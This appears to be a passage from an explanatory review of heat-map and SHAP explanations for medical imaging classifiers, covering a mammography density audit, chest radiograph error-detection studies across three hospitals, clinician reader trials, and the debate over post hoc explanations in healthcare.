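Another test measured reliance on the lesion without using any map. Jaheen filled in the lesion and a 5 mm margin from the surrounding tissue and recorded the drop in the calibrated logit. He then subtracted the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. A positive result means the classifier relied on the lesion more than on other tissue. The result was 0.34 lower on average in dense breasts (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.52). Since e^(−0.34) is 0.71, filling in a lesion changed the odds by a factor that was typically 29% smaller in dense breasts.

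Because this finding concerns the classifiers themselves, an accurate SHAP map of them should tend to assign lower attributions to lesions in dense breasts. A low attribution there could correctly reflect that the classifier partly misses the cancer.

The maps located cancers less often in dense breasts. Grad-CAM's peak was on the lesion or within 5 mm of it in 44% of dense breasts and 58% of the others. Jaheen also measured the ratio of saliency per pixel inside the lesion to saliency per pixel in the rest of the breast. This ratio is expressed in bits, so a decrease of one bit means the ratio is halved.

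| Dense minus non-dense | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks on the lesion, per 100 cancers | −14.1 | −10.4 | −12.7 |
| Lesion-to-background ratio, bits | −0.86 | −0.62 | −1.27 |
| Same ratio, adjusted for case mix | −0.15 | +0.10 | −0.56 |

Much of the gap came from the kinds of cancer in each group. Calcifications, clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 59% of the lesions in dense breasts and 32% in the others. On average, the maps marked them less well than masses. After adjustment for such differences, the gap remained statistically significant only for occlusion, mostly because of one of the three CNN designs. When the adjustment could differ between methods, the gap was not significant for any method.

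Two controls helped separate the effect of the image from that of the classifier. The first was a map made without a classifier, by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a lightly blurred one, which leaves small spots that stand out from their surroundings. Its ratio was 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so some of the gap comes from the images themselves. All three methods had larger gaps, but only occlusion's was significantly larger after correction for multiple tests. The second control used networks with random weights, for Grad-CAM on every classifier and for integrated gradients on ResNet-50. Their maps showed no density gap, which suggests that the gap depends partly on what the classifiers had learned.

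The gap for integrated gradients may be partly due to its black reference. Dense tissue is white, so the difference from black is large throughout a dense breast, with or without a tumour. A SHAP map with a black reference would have the same problem. References from healthy dense breasts could reduce it, but the audit didn't include them.

### Overlap with a lesion outline

Overlap with a lesion outline, like agreement with autopsy findings, is not the same as faithfulness. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) measured both overlap and faithfulness on 3,064 MRI slices showing three types of brain tumour. They trained one CNN normally and another with an extra objective that rewarded Grad-CAM maps for flipping or cropping in the same way as the image.

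| Grad-CAM score | Normal training | Extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| Peak inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Superpixel removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Overlap improved on both measures, but only one of the three faithfulness tests, insertion, improved. Deletion got worse and the third test stayed the same. The extra objective may have changed where Grad-CAM's maps were brightest without making them better at marking what the classifier uses.

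With normal training, the CNN recognised 95% of pituitary tumours, but only 3% of the map lay inside the tumour. Earlier research had found that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from other parts of the slice, such as the anatomy visible at the level where it was taken. A map that lay mostly outside the tumour might therefore be accurate. Its deletion score of 0.07 was the best of the three tumour types, but its insertion score of 0.43 was the worst. The CNN may have assigned a low probability of pituitary tumour to almost any incomplete image, in which case even a poor map would have scored well on deletion.

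In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) compared maps with the effect of covering each patch of a chest radiograph in grey. For three versions of MedGemma, a model that answers questions about medical images, the correlation between integrated gradients and the size of these effects was between −0.21 and −0.28, so patches with larger attributions tended to matter slightly less to the answer. Expected gradients could fail in the same way, since it also follows gradients along a path from a reference. However, the result comes from a language model and may not hold for a diagnostic CNN.

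## Chest radiographs at three hospitals: can a map reveal a wrong diagnosis?

A doctor who sees a heat map beside a diagnosis mostly wants to know whether the diagnosis is right. Even a faithful map may not help, because it describes the classifier rather than the patient. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether maps could identify a classifier's errors, both at the hospital that supplied its training images and at other hospitals. They applied SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM to a CNN and a vision transformer trained on the same radiographs, so the study also directly compares SHAP maps of the two designs.

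### Two networks and 303,768 decisions

The CNN was a DenseNet-121, and the transformer was a ViT-B/16, which divided each 320 × 320-pixel radiograph into 400 patches. Both were trained on 76,491 radiographs from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each network outputs 14 logits, which are the log-odds of 14 findings.

Chapagai and colleagues tested the networks on 21,834 other NIH radiographs, 720 from Stanford Hospital in California and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi, which the study treats as one site. They counted each pair of a radiograph and a finding as one decision. Panels of three or five radiologists had labelled the Stanford and Hanoi images. The NIH labels came from the text of radiology reports and contain more errors.

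Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive calls were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so a reliable warning sign would have been valuable.

### The decision margin

A network makes a positive call when its probability p for a finding exceeds a threshold t, which Chapagai and colleagues tuned on NIH images. The decision margin is the distance between the two in log-odds:

margin = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(t/(1 − t)).

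If the threshold for pneumonia is 0.25 and the probability is 0.40, the log-odds margin is −0.41 − (−1.10) = 0.69, so the odds are twice the odds at the threshold. The call is positive even though the probability is below one half.

Positive cases had up to eight times the weight of negative ones in training. If this raises the log-odds by the same amount for every image, the increase cancels in the margin, because the threshold comes from the same raised scores.

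### Anatomical enrichment

To reduce each map to one number, Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly its attributions were concentrated on the chest. Software outlined the lungs and heart, and they enlarged the outline to include the lower corners of the chest, where fluid collects. Anatomical enrichment is

E = (share of the attribution inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers).

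If the region covers 50% of the image and contains 80% of the attribution, E is 0.80/0.50 = 1.6. An evenly spread map has an E of 1, and the highest possible value for this image is 2. Dividing by the area accounts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest.

Enrichment is a coarse measure because the region contains all the healthy tissue in the chest as well as, on average, 96% to 99% of the area that radiologists marked as abnormal. A map that highlights a nodule in the left lung can have the same enrichment as one that highlights a healthy part of the right lung.

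### Fifty references, 100 samples and no negative values

Chapagai and colleagues computed the SHAP maps with expected gradients, using 50 randomly chosen NIH radiographs as references and 100 samples per map. To save computation, they explained only positive calls, on up to 500 radiographs per site for each network. They do not state whether they applied SHAP to the logit or the probability. The two can give different maps, so the choice could alter enrichment.

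The SHAP maps for all three sites used the same NIH reference images. Attributions for a Hanoi radiograph can therefore reflect disease as well as differences between the hospitals in patient posture or image processing.

Before calculating enrichment, Chapagai and colleagues discarded all negative attributions, which are the evidence against the finding. In an invented example, two radiographs each have attributions of +2 inside the chest region and +0.5 outside it, but the second also has −2 inside. If the region covers half of each image, both have an enrichment of 1.6, although the attributions raise the log-odds by 2.5 in the first radiograph and by 0.5 in the second. Readers also need the negative values to check local accuracy.

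Discarding negative values also makes random noise more harmful, and the random error is about 1.4 times as large with half of the SHAP library's default number of samples. In a complete map, positive and negative errors largely cancel when the software adds up the pixels in a region. If the software drops the negative values, the positive errors remain. Suppose a map has true positive attributions totaling 2, with 90% of them in a chest region that covers half the image, giving an enrichment of 1.8. If noise adds positive values that total 1, spread evenly over the image, the chest region contains 2.3 of 3.0 and the enrichment falls to 1.53.

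This pull towards 1 could hide a real difference between the maps of correct and incorrect diagnoses. But it is unlikely to explain the study's main result, because Grad-CAM uses no random samples and performed barely better.

### SHAP enrichment against the margin

Chapagai and colleagues measured how well each score separated correct from incorrect positive calls. The table gives the area under the curve, which is above 0.5 if correct calls tend to have higher scores.

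| Score | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, decision margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| CNN, SHAP enrichment | 0.454 | Graph only | 0.556 |
| CNN, LIME enrichment | 0.496 | 0.411 | 0.600 |
| Transformer, decision margin | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.681 |
| Transformer, SHAP and LIME enrichment | 0.470–0.544 | 0.470–0.544 | 0.470–0.544 |

For the CNN at the NIH, SHAP maps of wrong calls were slightly more concentrated on the chest than maps of correct calls. In Hanoi, the reverse was true. A doctor who trusted maps with most of their red on the chest would have been slightly misled at the NIH and slightly helped in Hanoi. For the transformer, SHAP enrichment was close to chance at every site.

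The CNN's SHAP values are also fairly close to chance. The 95% confidence interval for LIME at Stanford extends about 0.05 in each direction, and an interval of that width around 0.454 or 0.556 would have one end near 0.5. But the reversal is more believable because LIME and Grad-CAM changed in the same direction between the NIH and Hanoi.

The margin did better at every site, with areas of 0.61 to 0.69, which is still modest. Its figures cover many more calls than the SHAP figures, so the two were not compared on the same set of cases. For the CNN in Hanoi, keeping only the half of positive calls with the largest margins would have reduced the share that were false from 57% to 42%.

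### Disagreement between SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM

The methods often gave different enrichment values for the same call. Chapagai and colleagues measured their agreement with rank correlations.

| Methods compared | CNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and Grad-CAM | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| SHAP and LIME | 0.06 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| LIME and Grad-CAM | 0.06 to 0.45 | 0.08 to 0.22 |

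Each range covers all three sites, and a range given for several pairs applies to each of them. SHAP agreed mainly with Grad-CAM on the CNN and mainly with LIME on the transformer, so a developer has to consider the architecture when choosing a second method to confirm a SHAP map. Even the high correlations don't show that two methods marked the same pixels, since one could mark the left lung and the other the right and their enrichment would be equal.

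Chapagai and colleagues suggest that disagreement between methods might itself be a sign of error, but they did not test this.

The low figures for Grad-CAM on the transformer also show why a comparison of architectures needs the same mapping method for both. Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle, in *Is our attention misplaced?*, report that a transformer's maps agreed better with radiologists' marks than a CNN's did, at 94.7% against 88.1% on chest radiographs. But they made the CNN's maps by covering parts of the image and the transformer's maps by attention rollout, so the method may account for the difference. Their measure also counts unmarked background as agreement, so if radiologists marked 5% of an image, a blank map would agree with them on the other 95%.

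### Grad-CAM and the gain from adding enrichment

Chapagai and colleagues used only Grad-CAM for their largest tests because it is much faster. In a Stanford benchmark, the brightest point of the CNN's map fell inside the radiologists' outline of the finding 57.5% of the time, compared with 38.1% for the transformer's map. Other radiologists, asked to mark one point for each finding, placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

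Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a map that locates disease poorly could still help predict whether a call is correct, beyond what the margin predicts. They fitted a logistic regression on half of the NIH test patients, predicting correctness from the margin and from how closely the network's outputs for a radiograph and its mirror image agreed. They then added Grad-CAM enrichment and compared the two versions on other patients. The confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 in the area under the curve for either network at any site.

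For the CNN in Hanoi, adding enrichment lowered the area under the curve from 0.669 to 0.646. The regression had been fitted on NIH data, where diagnoses with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, whereas in Hanoi they were more often right. Refitting the regression on Hanoi data corrected the direction of this relationship, but the change in area of +0.009 was too small to distinguish from zero.

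The mixture of findings probably explains much of the reversal. In Hanoi, the CNN made 195 positive calls for infiltration, an ill-defined opacity in the lung, but only 58 radiographs had it. So at least 137 of the calls were wrong, and their median enrichment was low, at 1.33. Calls of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, had a median of 1.94. If one finding has more false calls than the other, a score that differs between the two findings can appear to separate right calls from wrong ones. Within single findings, enrichment did this better than chance in only three of 20 comparisons for the CNN and none of 23 for the transformer, while the margin did so in 14 and 18.

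Enrichment was more informative about negative calls. When the CNN missed a finding, its Grad-CAM map for that finding was usually more concentrated on the chest than the map for a correct negative call (in 78% of pairs in Hanoi). Many of these misses had real evidence that fell just short of the threshold. The margin already identified them better than enrichment did, and adding enrichment to the regression fitted at the NIH again barely improved it.

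### Why a confident error can have a plausible map

The software calculates a SHAP map from the image, the references and the network, without using the true diagnosis. Local accuracy holds whether or not the network's output is correct.

Suppose the base value for a lung nodule is −3 and two patients' radiographs both have log-odds of 1, so the attributions in each must add up to +4. In the first radiograph, a nodule contributes the whole +4. In the second, a rib crossing a blood vessel looks like a nodule and also contributes +4. Both maps show one red spot in the lung, and their enrichment can be identical. The second map is faithful because the network did respond to that spot, although it mistook the spot for a nodule.

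Chapagai and colleagues show that a similar link holds exactly for the DenseNet's class activation map. Grad-CAM shows this map with the negative values removed. The network's last step averages each feature over a 10 × 10 grid and takes a weighted sum of the averages, so the average value of the full class activation map equals the logit minus a constant. A confident false positive must therefore have strong evidence somewhere on that map, just as a true positive does.

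The margin doesn't use the true diagnosis either, but it helps identify errors because they are more common near the threshold. The location of the evidence would help too if wrong calls tended to rely on different parts of the image from correct ones. That happened in the COVID-19 classifiers that relied on text markers. It was rare in this study by the Grad-CAM measure, since fewer than 3% of the CNN's positive calls had an enrichment below 1. Also, some calls counted as errors at the NIH may be correct, because the reports omitted a real finding.

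A misleading feature can also lie inside the chest. Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, found that maps of their transformer sometimes marked the chest tube used to treat a pneumothorax instead of the pneumothorax itself. Such a map would count as plausible under enrichment, but a radiologist could recognise the tube and question the prediction.

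### Do maps help clinicians notice errors?

Chapagai and colleagues didn't test the maps with human readers, so their results don't show how a radiologist would interpret them. Other studies have tested this, mostly with maps other than SHAP.

Wollek and colleagues asked three radiologists to look for pneumothorax on 160 radiographs, first with the transformer's prediction and then with a map as well. With the map, their sensitivity rose from 64% to 65% (five more detections in 330 readings) and their specificity stayed at 84%. They rated 46% of the attention-based maps useful when the prediction was wrong and 48% when it was right. These ratings don't show whether the radiologists found maps of wrong predictions useful because those maps exposed the error.

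University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomized trial that included deliberately biased models. The 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from case notes and chest radiographs. Some heat maps marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when shown alone and by 9.1 points when shown with heat maps. The difference of 2.3 points was not statistically significant, though the confidence interval includes a benefit of up to 7.2 points.

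Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, obtained a more favourable result. They randomly assigned 113 radiologists to look for lung lesions using either an AI score alone or a score and a heat map. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.1% without heat maps and 83.8% with them. Sensitivity was 90.4% in both groups, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms.

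The heat maps made radiologists more willing to accept correct AI predictions, which they followed 82.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% in the group without heat maps. But radiologists with heat maps overruled only 50.8% of the wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% in the other group. Senoner and colleagues write in their discussion that heat maps made experts more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but this was true only of the factory workers who inspected circuit boards in their other experiment. The evidence on wrong diagnoses is limited, because the AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on only five of the 50 radiographs, with two missed lesions and three false alarms.

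Average results can also hide differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with a model's estimate and 14.3 days when they also saw an explanation, which compared parts of the image with training images. The last improvement was not significant, and some clinicians did worse with the explanation than without it. The clinicians' confidence rose slightly at each stage.

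*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. Some studies in the review found that explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust in it, which is the effect a warning sign should have. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a gradient-based map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

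### The false-hope argument and its critics

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued against relying on such maps in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They argued that explanations produced after a prediction can't assure a doctor that the prediction is right for a particular patient, because showing how a model reached its output doesn't show that the output is true. They recommend testing the model thoroughly, at its own hospital and at others, as a more direct route to safety. The example of the rib and the nodule supports their first point, since a perfectly accurate map can accompany a false diagnosis.

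Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, reply that critics expect too much of explanations. Human experts often can't describe how they reached a judgement, yet colleagues still find their explanations useful. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* records the related reply that the ideal gas law explains how gases behave even though it simplifies them. Both replies answer the complaint that explanations are only approximate, but neither helps a doctor decide whether a particular prediction is wrong.

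Hatherley and colleagues also point to practical benefits. They cite the improvement of 4.7 percentage points in Senoner and colleagues' trial, which is good evidence that heat maps can help radiologists. But they repeat the claim that heat maps helped users overrule wrong predictions, which the radiologists' results contradict.

They also argue that explanations can help users predict how a model's output will change when its input changes, and they cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which this happened. For images, however, Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP values predicted the effects of small changes to single pixels hardly better than chance.

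Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations can make people rely too much on AI. They suggest that doctors record their own judgement before seeing the prediction and the map, and that hospitals also supply information about the model's reliability and training data. This brings them closer to Ghassemi and colleagues, because such information has to come from testing to be reliable.

Such testing exposed the most serious failure that Chapagai and colleagues found. With the thresholds tuned at the NIH, the CNN detected 42.4% of oedema (fluid in the lungs) cases there but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford radiographs well, with an area under the curve of 0.83, so a new threshold could recover many of the missed cases. A system that shows maps only for positive calls would have given doctors an oedema map for almost none of the Stanford cases.
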